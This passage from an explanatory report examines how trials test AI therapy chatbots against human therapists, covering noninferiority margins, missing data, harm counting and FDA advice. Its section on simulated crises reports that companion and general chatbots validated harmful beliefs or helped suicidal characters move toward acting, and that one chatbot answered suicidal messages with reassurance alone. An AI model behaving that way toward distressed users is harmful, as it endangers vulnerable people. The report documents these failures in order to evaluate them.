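Intention-to-treat analysis protects the balance that randomization creates, but the ieso study used propensity matching instead of randomization. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to be in the program group, based on their starting GAD-7 and PHQ-9 scores, their age and whether they had a chronic physical illness. They then paired each participant with the past patient whose estimated likelihood was closest.

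The matching worked well for the characteristics it used. The average starting GAD-7 score was 12.5 in the program group, 12.6 in the typed CBT group and 12.9 in the face-to-face group. But the matching left out the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which measures how much a person's problems interfere with work and daily life, with higher scores meaning more interference. The program group began at 14.9 on this scale and the typed CBT group at 10.8, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Starting with more trouble in daily life may have left the program's users more room to improve or made them harder to treat.

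The groups also differed in ways that don't appear in any table. About 70% of the program's users came through advertisements and emails rather than the company's therapy referrals, and may have been keener to try an app than the average patient. The therapy patients had been treated earlier, those in the face-to-face service from 2017 to 2021. Only five of the matched face-to-face patients were treated in 2020 or 2021, so the pandemic probably had little effect, but therapists, waiting times and referral rules may have changed for other reasons.

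*External comparator studies* explains that records usually show who received a treatment but not who was meant to receive it, so a true intention-to-treat group is rarely available. The ieso team's therapy groups included only people who had started treatment, whereas the program group included people who enrolled and hardly used it. This made the test harder for the program, which may account for some of its 1.2-point shortfall against typed CBT.

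Designs like this are reasonable as an early test, because Palmer and colleagues drew their comparison patients from services that used the same clinical assessments and questionnaires, and nobody had to wait for treatment because of the study. But an unmeasured difference between the groups that shifted scores by only 0.4 GAD-7 points would overturn the intention-to-treat result against face-to-face CBT. It would take a difference of 1.9 points to overturn the per-protocol result, but that result has the selection problem described above.

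The researchers call for a randomized trial with ratings by clinicians, but people would drop out of that trial too. If it needed final scores from 525 people per group, as in the earlier example of a 1-point margin, and 32% of participants dropped out, it would have to enroll about 770 per group. The extra participants would narrow the interval but would not correct any bias from the missing scores, so spending money on reaching people who have quit may improve the result more than spending it on recruiting.

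## A worked example: AI against human feedback for social anxiety

The Stockholm trial by Hlynsson and colleagues has much of what the ieso study lacked. The researchers randomly assigned people to AI or human feedback, set a noninferiority margin, and included both a self-help group and a waitlist. They still could not show that AI feedback was noninferior.

Every group except the waitlist worked through the same nine-week online CBT program. Its modules explain social anxiety, have people test their fearful predictions and gradually lead them into situations they avoid. Four groups also received written feedback on their homework about once a week. Each message had about 200 to 350 words, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026). The human feedback was written by thirteen therapists,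 ten of whom were psychology students in their final semester.

### Six groups and a deliberate deception

Patients usually know whether a person or a machine is treating them. If they expect less from AI and therefore improve less, the AI looks worse for a reason unrelated to the quality of its messages. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial in which people with social anxiety took the antidepressant escitalopram. Those whose doctors described it as an "active placebo" responded less than a third as often as those who knew what it was.

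To separate the two effects, the Stockholm team randomized who wrote the feedback and also what participants heard about it.

| Who wrote the feedback | What the researchers told participants | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 |
| AI | Human therapist | 44 |
| Human therapist | Human therapist | 45 |
| Human therapist | AI | 43 |
| Nobody (self-help with the same program) | No feedback | 44 |
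| Nobody (waitlist) | Program available after nine weeks | 43 |

Participants agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment, and an ethics authority approved the plan. Afterwards everyone could ask who had written their feedback, and about one in five did. The therapists knew that the researchers might present their messages as AI-written, but not to which patients.

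The main outcome was the Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN), a 17-item questionnaire about fear, avoidance and physical discomfort. Each item is scored from 0 to 4, so totals run from 0 to 68, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Participants averaged about 40 at the start. The noninferiority margin was 0.30 standard deviations. Starting scores had a standard deviation of 11.07, so AI feedback could be up to 3.32 points worse than human feedback and still count as noninferior. For this test the researchers combined the two AI groups and the two human groups, giving 88 people on each side.

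ISRCTN registered the trial on April 9, 2026, although recruitment had begun in August or September 2025 and ended in April 2026. Hlynsson and colleagues describe the margin as prespecified, but outsiders can't check this against a public record from before the trial. Late registration would let researchers choose a margin that suits their data. This seems unlikely to have happened here, since the results didn't meet the reported margin.

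### The result against the margin

After treatment, people with AI feedback scored on average 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. Because 5.91 is well above the noninferiority margin of 3.32, the trial did not establish noninferiority. It also did not establish that AI feedback was worse, since the interval includes AI feedback being better by more than the margin.

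In the abstract, the researchers print this interval beside a standardized difference of 0.10, so a reader could think both are in the same units. In standard deviations, the interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.53.

Only 48 of the 88 people in each group filled in the final questionnaire. The main analysis still included everyone, because participants had also completed the SPIN every week and the statistical model could use the scores of people who later stopped answering. This approach relies on the same missing-at-random assumption as the analysis in Gahm's trial.

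Among the 96 people who answered, the average final score was 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback. After adjusting for starting scores, the difference was 3.12 points, with an interval from −1.24 to 7.48. This is nearly three times the main estimate, but it leaves out 45% of each group. Hlynsson and colleagues reasonably prefer the main analysis, though it depends on assumptions about the missing people. AI feedback would have passed the noninferiority test only if the 40 participants in the AI group with missing final scores had been roughly 5.7 points better off than the model assumed, with the human group unchanged.

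The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines a weak prior assumption about the true difference with the data to estimate the probability of each possible value. It gave a 79% probability that the two kinds of feedback were within 3.32 points of each other, a 17% probability that AI feedback was worse by more than that, and a 4% probability that it was better by more than that.

A noninferiority test requires much stronger evidence than these figures provide. In a Bayesian analysis with a weak prior, a treatment that only just passes with a 95% interval has about a 2.5% probability of being worse by more than the margin, compared with about one in six here.

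The AI groups would have met some common noninferiority margins on two secondary outcomes. The difference was 0.49 points on the PHQ-9 (−0.99 to 1.97) and 0.31 on the GAD-7 (−1.16 to 1.78). The upper ends are just inside the 2-point PHQ-9 margin from the earlier examples and the 1.8-point GAD-7 margin of the ieso study. But these results come from the 95 people who finished, and the program was meant to treat social anxiety, not depression. If the team had been free to choose its main outcome after seeing the results, it could have reported noninferiority.

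### A wider margin or a larger trial

The trial stopped early, with 263 people instead of the planned 480. A full trial would have had 160 people in each group in the main comparison instead of 88. If the dropout rate and the spread of scores had stayed the same, the interval would have been √(88/160), or about 0.74, times as wide, with a half-width of about 3.5 points instead of 4.8.

| Trial | Upper end of the interval | Margin | Noninferior? |
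|---|---|---|---|
| As run | 5.91 | 3.32 (0.30 SD) | No |
| As run, with a wider margin | 5.91 | 5.54 (0.50 SD) | No |
| 160 per side, same difference | About 4.7 | 3.32 | No |
| 160 per side, no observed difference | About 3.5 | 3.32 | No, narrowly |
| 430 per side, same difference | About 3.3 | 3.32 | Yes, barely |

The trial would not have shown noninferiority even with a margin of 0.50 standard deviations, the wide margin that several telehealth researchers used. With full recruitment and the same 1.15-point difference, it would have shown noninferiority at that margin but not at the trial's own margin.

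The fourth row shows that 160 people per side would not quite have been enough to show noninferiority, even if the two kinds of feedback had produced identical scores. The registered plan was for more than 85% power, but the precision the trial achieved implies about 46% for a full sample if the treatments are equally good. For the 88 per side who took part, it implies about 28%, although Hlynsson and colleagues estimated 50% to 60%. Missing final scores probably explain much of the shortfall.

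If the Stockholm team's planned larger study has the same margin, dropout and spread of scores, a noninferiority test with 90% power will need nearly 490 people per side. That is about twice the 234 in the earlier table, which did not allow for dropout. A simpler design would also help, since a third of the participants in the six-group trial received no feedback and so were not part of the main comparison.

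### Did the feedback help at all?

The program worked. After nine weeks, people in the five treatment groups scored 13.64 points lower on the SPIN than people in the waitlist group (95% interval 9.31 to 17.96). The waitlist group ended at 40.0, close to the participants' starting average.

But the researchers were replacing the feedback, not the program, so the trial needed to show that feedback adds a benefit, and it didn't. The four groups with feedback scored 0.96 points worse than the self-help group, with an interval from 4.69 points better to 6.60 points worse. Among people who completed the final questionnaire, the average score was 24.2 with human feedback and 24.4 without feedback.

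This is a less obvious form of the assay sensitivity problem. The trial could detect the difference between treatment and no treatment, but perhaps not between good and bad feedback.

When planning the trial, the researchers expected guidance to add 0.46 standard deviations over self-help, or about 5.1 SPIN points. The margin of 3.32 points therefore allowed AI feedback to lose about 65% of the expected benefit of human feedback. Requiring it to keep at least half would have meant a margin of about 2.5 points. The estimated benefit was also lower than planned, as even the favorable end of the interval, 4.69, is below 5.1.

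The self-help result is uncertain because only 20 of that group's 44 members filled in the final questionnaire. Hlynsson and colleagues warn that their findings do not show that support is unnecessary. They also cite *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, by So, Sekizawa and colleagues, as a sign that AI support can increase engagement and improvement in self-guided CBT for depression. If a later trial confirms that feedback adds little, though, a clinic could offer the program without feedback from either AI or people.

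Comparing results with those of earlier trials would not have solved the problem. In *Anna vs. Judith*, the same Stockholm group randomized 102 adults with social anxiety to one of two AI-delivered smartphone therapies or a waitlist. The waitlist group improved by 0.54 standard deviations on the SPIN over four weeks, while the waitlist group in the feedback trial hardly changed over nine weeks. Neither AI therapy did significantly better than the waitlist by the end of treatment, though one of them, a psychodynamic therapy, was ahead a month later. If improvement without treatment can differ this much between two trials by the same team with the same questionnaire, the constancy assumption is a weak basis for a margin.

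### What participants expected from AI

Before randomization, 349 applicants rated how credible the treatment would be with human feedback and with AI feedback. The human version averaged 35.0 and the AI version 30.0. About 74% found the human version more credible, 14% found the AI version more credible and 12% rated them equally.

These doubts had no detectable effect on symptoms. After treatment, people told their feedback came from AI scored 0.73 points better than those told it came from a human, with an interval from 5.52 points better to 4.06 worse. Ratings of the alliance with whoever wrote the feedback did not differ significantly either.

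The deception was only partly successful. Participants rated the source of their feedback from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those told it was human gave an average of 46.5, and those told it was AI gave 26.5. Only people who had a human therapist and were told so averaged above 50, at 58.3. The trial therefore compared two groups that both leaned toward AI on average, and firmer beliefs might have had a larger effect. Participants gave this rating only once, after treatment, so their answers could also reflect how well they had done.

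A clinic would normally tell patients the truth, so the most relevant comparison is between people who knew they had AI feedback and people who knew they had human feedback. Adding the estimated effects of the real and the stated source (1.11 and −0.73) gives a result about 0.4 points worse for the AI group. But with only 44 or 45 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 6.4 points better to 7.2 points worse. Misleading some participants about the source helps to explain why a difference arises, but it halves the number who received what a clinic would offer.

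Huang and colleagues used a different deception in their trial of CBT for anxious young adults. They told both treatment groups that the therapist was an AI, though student counselors wrote the replies in one of them. No one in that group spontaneously said they suspected a human before being told. They still rated the benefit of their therapy higher than the chatbot group did, at 63.7 against 54.0 on a scale from 15 to 75. Both groups were told the same thing about their therapist, so that can't explain the difference in ratings. Anxiety fell by 3.57 points on the GAD-7 with the student counselors and 1.94 with the chatbot.

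Their chatbot used a much older model than the Stockholm trial did, and it held whole conversations instead of commenting on homework. The students had also learned to imitate an AI's style, which may have made their replies more mechanical. The two trials therefore don't contradict each other. Hiding the source removes one bias, but it can change how the human therapists work.

### What the headlines left out

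Hlynsson and colleagues state in the abstract that noninferiority "was not established". Stockholm University's headline was "Social anxiety improved almost equally regardless of who provided the support". Delaryd (2026) wrote in *AI fick patienter med social ångest att må bättre* ("AI made patients with social anxiety feel better") that AI was almost as effective as a human therapist.

"Almost equally" fairly describes the 1.15-point estimate, but it leaves out the interval, which extends to a loss of more than half a standard deviation. The Swedish headline also attributes the improvement to AI, although people who got no feedback improved just as much.

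The university's summary of the scores is slightly off too. It gives averages of about 28 points for the AI group and 26 for the therapist group, but the researchers' table has 28.2 and 24.2, a gap of 4 points rather than 2. The average across all four feedback groups was 26.2, so someone may have copied that figure by mistake.

In places, the researchers are also more optimistic than the result allows. They suggest that the barrier to AI-supported therapy may lie "in expectations rather than outcomes", which assumes the outcomes are known to be similar. Within the past three years, Carlbring has received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback. Still, the researchers published the failed test, the completer analysis and the lack of benefit from feedback, so readers can see how uncertain the result is.

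### Woebot against group therapy

A chatbot has met the criterion for noninferiority in a randomized trial. In *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared a version of Woebot for teenagers with group CBT over video. They recruited patients aged 13 to 17 at a children's hospital in the southeastern United States. The chatbot group had 71 patients and the therapy group had 70, and each treatment lasted four weeks.

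The main symptom measure was the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. The noninferiority margin was 2 points. After four weeks, the chatbot group scored 0.67 points better. The upper end of the 95% interval is 0.96 in the paper's text and 0.82 in its abstract, both well below 2. A per-protocol analysis and three other checks led to the same conclusion.

The trial enrolled only 141 of a planned 260 patients. The shortfall made noninferiority harder to show, so the comparison with group CBT is a larger problem.

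- The therapy group's scores fell by only 1.74 points, from 11.16 to 9.42. Unless untreated teenagers would have got worse, a chatbot with no effect at all would have been within the 2-point margin.
- No untreated group shows whether either treatment worked. The adults on the Therabot trial's waitlist, who probably started with more severe depression, improved by more than this therapy group did in the same four weeks.
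- The hospital normally offered six group sessions. The researchers cut the course to four to match the chatbot's, and they acknowledge that this could have increased the risk of a false positive.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that Woebot would be half a point better than the group, according to the protocol, published earlier under the same title (*A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, 2023). That assumption reduces the number of patients a trial appears to need. Neither patients nor staff were blinded, and patients rated their own symptoms.

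About 28% of patients had no complete final score, partly because an automatic reminder had failed. Gleason and colleagues estimated each missing score five times and analyzed the average as if it were a real answer, which makes the interval too narrow. This made little difference here. Among the 101 patients with complete scores, the chatbot was 1.49 points better, and the upper end of the interval was 0.56.

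Woebot Health paid for the trial, and several of its employees were among the researchers. The company had announced the result in 2023 in a release titled *First Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Woebot to Clinician-Led Psychotherapy*. There it claimed noninferiority, but it also called the improvements with the chatbot and with therapy "statistically indistinguishable", which is a weaker claim.

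In the conference poster behind the announcement, Robinson, Williams and colleagues used the term "intention-to-treat" for an analysis that left out everyone without a final score. They reported that 92% of the therapy group had followed the treatment as planned. The figure is 81% in the full paper, which counts all 70 patients. The later analysis is better, and its conclusion about depression is the same.

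The data support only the claim that, over four weeks, teenagers with mild to moderate symptoms did not do worse by a point or more with this chatbot than with four group sessions that may have helped them very little. Kai's result on depression has a firmer basis, because in that trial group therapy did better than the waitlist.

Neither the Woebot trial nor the Stockholm trial compared a chatbot with a therapist talking one-on-one with a patient. A trial of a program called Nook may come closer. ISRCTN's *Evaluating the efficacy of an AI-delivered, neurosymbolic, human-supervised digital intervention* describes a randomized noninferiority trial comparing the program with standard CBT-based talking therapy for young people and adults with depression or anxiety. The researchers applied for ethics approval in April 2026 and will compare symptoms nine weeks after randomization. Humans supervise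 the program, as they did the AI feedback in Stockholm.

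## Measuring harm

A trial like Nook's compares average symptoms, and an average can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose 10 of 500 chatbot users end up 15 points worse on the PHQ-9 than they would have with a therapist, enough to take someone from mild to severe depression. The chatbot group's average rises by only 0.3 points, well inside a 1-point margin. If those ten people stop answering questionnaires, the measured average may not rise at all. Researchers have to count harms separately, and they need far more participants to do it.

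### What zero events can show

Let p be the share of users whom a chatbot seriously harms. If harm to one user doesn't affect the others, the chance that a trial with n users contains nobody who was harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with zero harm is the one that makes this chance 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. It works for groups of more than 30.

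| Users, none of them harmed | Highest rate still compatible with the data |
|---|---|
| 106 (the size of the Therabot group) | 2.8%, or about 1 in 35 |
| 336 (the size of the Kai group) | 0.9%, or about 1 in 110 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 people harmed among a million users. The rule also has a 5% risk of error, twice the risk in the noninferiority tests described earlier. At 2.5%, the 3 in the rule becomes 3.7, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,700 users.

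*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, recommends checking any claim of zero events for how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many people they followed for how long. If researchers notice only half of the harms, the upper limit on the true rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If they would notice every harm and see none among 3,000 people followed for four weeks, they can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 per four weeks. At a steady risk, that limit is still about 1.3% a year.

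Heinz and colleagues report that staff in the Therabot trial stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Staff read every reply, but only after the chatbot had sent it, according to the National Elf Service. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages, or roughly one for every eight users. Nobody can tell from this trial what would have happened to the users without the staff.

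### Which harms to count

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) collected 119 papers for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They drew their list of 22 types of harm from 32 of these, all editorials, theoretical papers or similar work without new data. Data security came up most often (13 papers), followed by false information and bias (12 each). Nine papers raised high-risk cases such as suicide and psychosis. These counts show what researchers worry about, and the reviewers say the actual rates of harm are unknown. They searched only for harms, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

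The most important harms to measure in a trial of a therapy chatbot are worsening symptoms, crises that the software misses, dependence, and delay in getting other care.

Researchers can measure worsening as the share of people whose score rises by a set amount, such as 5 points on the PHQ-9. They also have to distinguish lasting harm from the discomfort that therapy often causes. In the Stockholm feedback trial, 47% of those who answered said they had felt more anxiety and 44% said painful memories had resurfaced. Both are common when people face situations they fear. Eleven people (9.8%) reported suicidal thoughts, although the researchers had excluded applicants at significant risk of suicide.

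Hlynsson and colleagues also compared the number of negative effects per person, out of a list of 20. The average was 4.4 with AI feedback and 3.7 with human feedback. They describe the AI feedback as "without greater harm", but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.60 fewer effects with AI feedback to 1.98 more, which is about half of the human group's average. The comparison covers only 93 of the 176 people assigned to receive feedback.

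Missed crises are harder to count because they trigger no alert. In a pilot study, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that nobody needed outreach. These results show that staff can handle alerts quickly, but not how many crises triggered no alert. To find missed crises, clinicians have to read a random sample of conversations without alerts. If they read 3,000 and find no missed crisis, up to 1 in 1,000 such conversations could still contain one. If the software correctly flags a crisis in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, it could then be missing half of all crises.

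Dependence on chatbots has no well-validated measure. Diel and colleagues found that many researchers had adapted questionnaires about smartphone or social media addiction. In one survey they cite, 76% of 1,000 users counted as lightly to moderately dependent, which is so high that the questionnaire may count ordinary use as dependence. Cause and effect are also unclear. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

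Specific changes in people's lives are easier to ask about. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, and researchers can ask a chatbot group and a therapy group about all three. Usage logs alone can't show whether a chatbot causes these harms. Dartmouth reports that use of Therabot rose at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. The chatbot may have supported people when no therapist was awake, or it may have kept them from sleeping.

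Delayed treatment is a possible harm because students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. Researchers can record when each participant first contacts a clinician and how ill they are by then.

### Setting a margin for harm

Some people get worse during any treatment, so researchers have to compare the chatbot's harm rate with the therapists'. Let H be the chatbot's rate minus the therapists' rate, and let m be the largest increase that would be acceptable. As with symptoms, the upper end of the 95% interval for H has to be below m. If both treatments really have the same harm rate, p, the earlier sample-size formula for 90% power becomes:

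**n per group = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² p(1 − p) / m²**

The rates and margins below are invented.

| Harm | Rate with therapists | Margin in percentage points | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear worsening of symptoms | 5% | 2.5 | About 1,600 |
| Suicidal crisis | 0.5% | 0.5 | About 4,200 |
| Suicide attempt | 0.1% | 0.1 | About 21,000 |

The formula is only approximate for the rarest events, but a trial with 525 people per group, enough for a 1-point margin on the PHQ-9, is clearly too small for any of these. If 5% of people in each group got worse, the trial could rule out only a rise to about 7.6% or more.

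Researchers should state the margin as the number of extra people harmed per 1,000, because the same ratio can mean very different amounts of harm. Doubling a rate of 0.1% harms one more person in 1,000, while doubling a rate of 5% harms 50 more. Researchers can reduce the sample size they need by combining several harms into one outcome, such as any suicide attempt, hospital admission or emergency visit. But the most common event then dominates the result, and it is often the least serious.

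The Limbic Care trial compared adverse events without a noninferiority margin, which limits what the comparison can establish. McFadyen and colleagues found that 37.0% of app users and 38.3% of workbook users reported at least one adverse event. No event was serious, and only one of the 190 reports in the app group mentioned the app negatively. The researchers called the proportions comparable, but a 95% interval calculated from them runs from about 10 percentage points lower in the app group to 7 points higher. The count also included injuries, infections and work stress. Events unrelated to the app occur about equally in both groups, so including them pulls the ratio of the two groups' rates toward 1 and can hide an increase in psychological harm.

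### How trials have looked for harm

In the video therapy trials, staff could step in when a patient was in danger, as they did in Gahm's trial. A therapist on video can ask for the patient's location and a relative's phone number before treatment starts and call local emergency services during a session.

Chatbot studies vary much more. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots built for mental health. One chatbot, Clare, blocked further use and directed people to crisis services when it detected a safety concern. Three studies described only general instructions to seek help in an emergency. HopeBot, which screens people for depression, responded to simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

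Only two of the 21 studies, the Therabot trial and a Woebot trial, had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event was. The Woebot trial recorded four instances of undesired behavior and no serious harm. But only some of its 160 participants used the generative version, so by the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on that version's rate of serious harm is at least 1.9%.

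Studies of other digital treatments have similar gaps. Of the 23 completed trials in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, 16 included some statement about adverse events, but only six reported them in the main results paper. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* covers 37 studies with young people. Three of these studies implied that no harm had occurred without explaining how the researchers had looked for it.

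Human therapy offers no reliable benchmark for harm either. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* cites a review of mental health research in which 21.4% of drug trials and none of the non-drug trials reported harms adequately.

Differences in how harm is recorded can bias a comparison in either direction. A chatbot stores every message, so staff may find more harm among its users because there is more to read. But a therapist may notice and report a patient's distress, while a chatbot user who feels worse may tell nobody. Researchers can reduce both problems by asking all participants, including those who have quit, the same questions on the same dates. Clinicians who don't know which treatment a person received can then judge how serious each event was.

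### Testing chatbots with simulated crises

Researchers can't ethically test a chatbot on thousands of suicidal people, but they can simulate such users. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with publicly available chatbots. A language model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model, GPT-5.4, labeled nine kinds of harmful behavior in the replies, such as validating harmful beliefs or helping the person move toward acting.

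| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two best chatbots produced at least one harmful behavior in nearly half of their conversations. Recognizing a crisis did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok fully recognized the risk in 85% of conversations but had one of the highest harm rates.

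None of these products is a treatment that researchers have tested in a trial, so the rates don't apply to Therabot or Kai. The ratings are also uncertain. Six experts checked the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but not whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly, and GPT-5.4 was judging a model also made by OpenAI. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behavior that increased most in the companion apps when characters moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. That category could also count a therapy chatbot's intended use as harm.

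*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checks an AI judge against clinicians by having both use the same form to rate 90 conversations simulated for the study. The method also identifies the first item that led to a bad rating, so developers can see what to fix.

Measured harm also depends on which behaviors a test counts. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd 2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk increased. A test that counts only harmful advice and referrals would miss this change, which might leave a person in distress feeling abandoned.

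Simulation can replace the early stages of testing on people. Developers can find dangerous replies before any patient sees them and repeat a rare situation as often as they like. But thousands of conversations with the same six characters don't represent thousands of different people. Test conversations also usually start with no history, whereas real users may have months of earlier chats, and risk can build up over days or weeks.

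Simulation can't show how a chatbot's reply affects someone. Diel and colleagues point out that some users may ignore a bad reply. Of the 29 studies they found on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to written cases or benchmarks, and they found no research that established whether inappropriate replies cause harm.

### After release

Once a chatbot is on the market, its developer can observe far more people, and for longer, than any trial could, including the suicidal and severely ill people whom trials exclude. Automated tools such as the one in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* can check conversations continuously, which helps to catch any decline after an update. News reports of individual cases, the subject of *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, can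 reveal harms that nobody was looking for.

Voluntary reports can't provide a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many harms go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises drug companies not to use such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Conversation logs give a better count but don't show what happens to users after they delete the app.

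Even a perfect count of crises among users would not show whether the chatbot caused them. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. Many of them may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already distressed. Staff at a therapy chatbot with 100,000 users might find 150 suicidal crises in a month. The chatbot may be causing 50 of them if similar people without it would have had 100, or preventing another 50 if they would have had 200.

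Drug researchers handle this by adding a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller already in use. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some liver problems whatever the treatment, so they added a group of similar size who received other care at the same time, and another 10,000 patients from a different period.

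A chatbot developer could do the same with health records, but people who choose a chatbot differ from those who don't, as in the ieso study. A health service could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which patients on its waiting list get the chatbot now and which get it six months later, then comparing emergency visits and suicide attempts in their records. Those records would include people who had stopped using the chatbot, and a national service could realistically include 21,000 people per group. The comparison would show whether the chatbot is safer than waiting, but not whether it is as safe as a therapist.

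## What evidence to require before deployment

Few health services will run a comparison that large before deciding whether to offer a chatbot, so most will have to rely on published trials. In November 2026 the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes its main figures.

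People who used the chatbots ended up 0.21 standard deviations less depressed than the comparison groups, or about 1 point on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. The 95% confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.41, or 0.1 to 2 points. When the reviewers used a stricter method that accounts for uncertainty about the true differences between the 20 trials, the interval included zero. Anxiety improved by 0.14 standard deviations, and that interval also includes zero.

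The trials were also weak. The reviewers judged 14 to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk, and rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low. The trials reported little about safety, and few followed people for more than three months.

Other reviews cover different sets of trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* includes only CBT chatbots, and *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes a meta-analysis of 18 trials of AI chatbots. Negative numbers in the table favor the chatbot.

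| Meta-analysis | Depression, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Anxiety, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trials of generative chatbots | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| CBT chatbots (10 trials for depression, 8 for anxiety) | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| 18 trials of AI chatbots | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.17) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

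All three suggest a small to moderate benefit for depression and less, or none, for anxiety. None shows how chatbots compare with therapists. The 18-trial analysis nevertheless called the benefit for depression "similar to that of face-to-face therapy". Its comparison groups included five waitlists, two untreated groups, four groups given books and two given usual care. No group was assigned to face-to-face therapy, so the similarity comes from comparing one set of trials with another, as Jacobson did with Therabot.

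Yesil makes a related mistake in writing that simpler rule-based platforms "achieve equivalent clinical trajectories". The figures in the summary include no equivalence test between generative and rule-based chatbots.

### What the FDA expects from a trial

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. The FDA's background document, *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), describes the agency's current approach. By the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It had also authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices without AI, most of them available only by prescription.

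Many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo, so the FDA says trials typically randomize people to the product or to a sham or active control. The control should match the product in everything except its therapeutic element. People should use the two for about as long and as often, and find them about equally easy to use. The agency also advises developers to have someone independent check the blinding before the main trial starts.

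A sham control is a much harder test than a waitlist, but it is difficult to design for a chatbot. A developer can remove the therapeutic part of a game and leave the graphics and scoring. In a conversation, sympathetic listening may be part of the treatment. If the sham chatbot also responds sympathetically, it may help people, and the trial will understate how much better the product is than nothing. If it talks only about films, participants will probably guess which version they have. One solution is to use two control groups, a general chatbot and an untreated group, as Kuta and colleagues did.

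The FDA listed noninferiority trials among the designs it wanted advice on, but neither published summary of the meeting recommends a margin.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers thought waitlists "may not be ideal controls". They wanted long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators, with participants who resemble real patients. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) adds that researchers should exclude as few people as possible, measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores, and count the crises the software misses. Testing should begin with clinicians supervising the chatbot.

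The advisers were more comfortable with chatbots for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. This makes sense for safety, but a trial of people with mild symptoms is the least likely to reveal that a chatbot is worse than a therapist. A developer who follows this advice by recruiting only people with mild symptoms should compare the chatbot with no treatment or a matched control, and should not claim that it works as well as therapy.

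### Removing the clinician

The advisers also suggested that trials may need to show that an autonomous chatbot performs as well as one with human involvement. This is a noninferiority claim, so it needs a margin, which depends on how much the supervised version helps.

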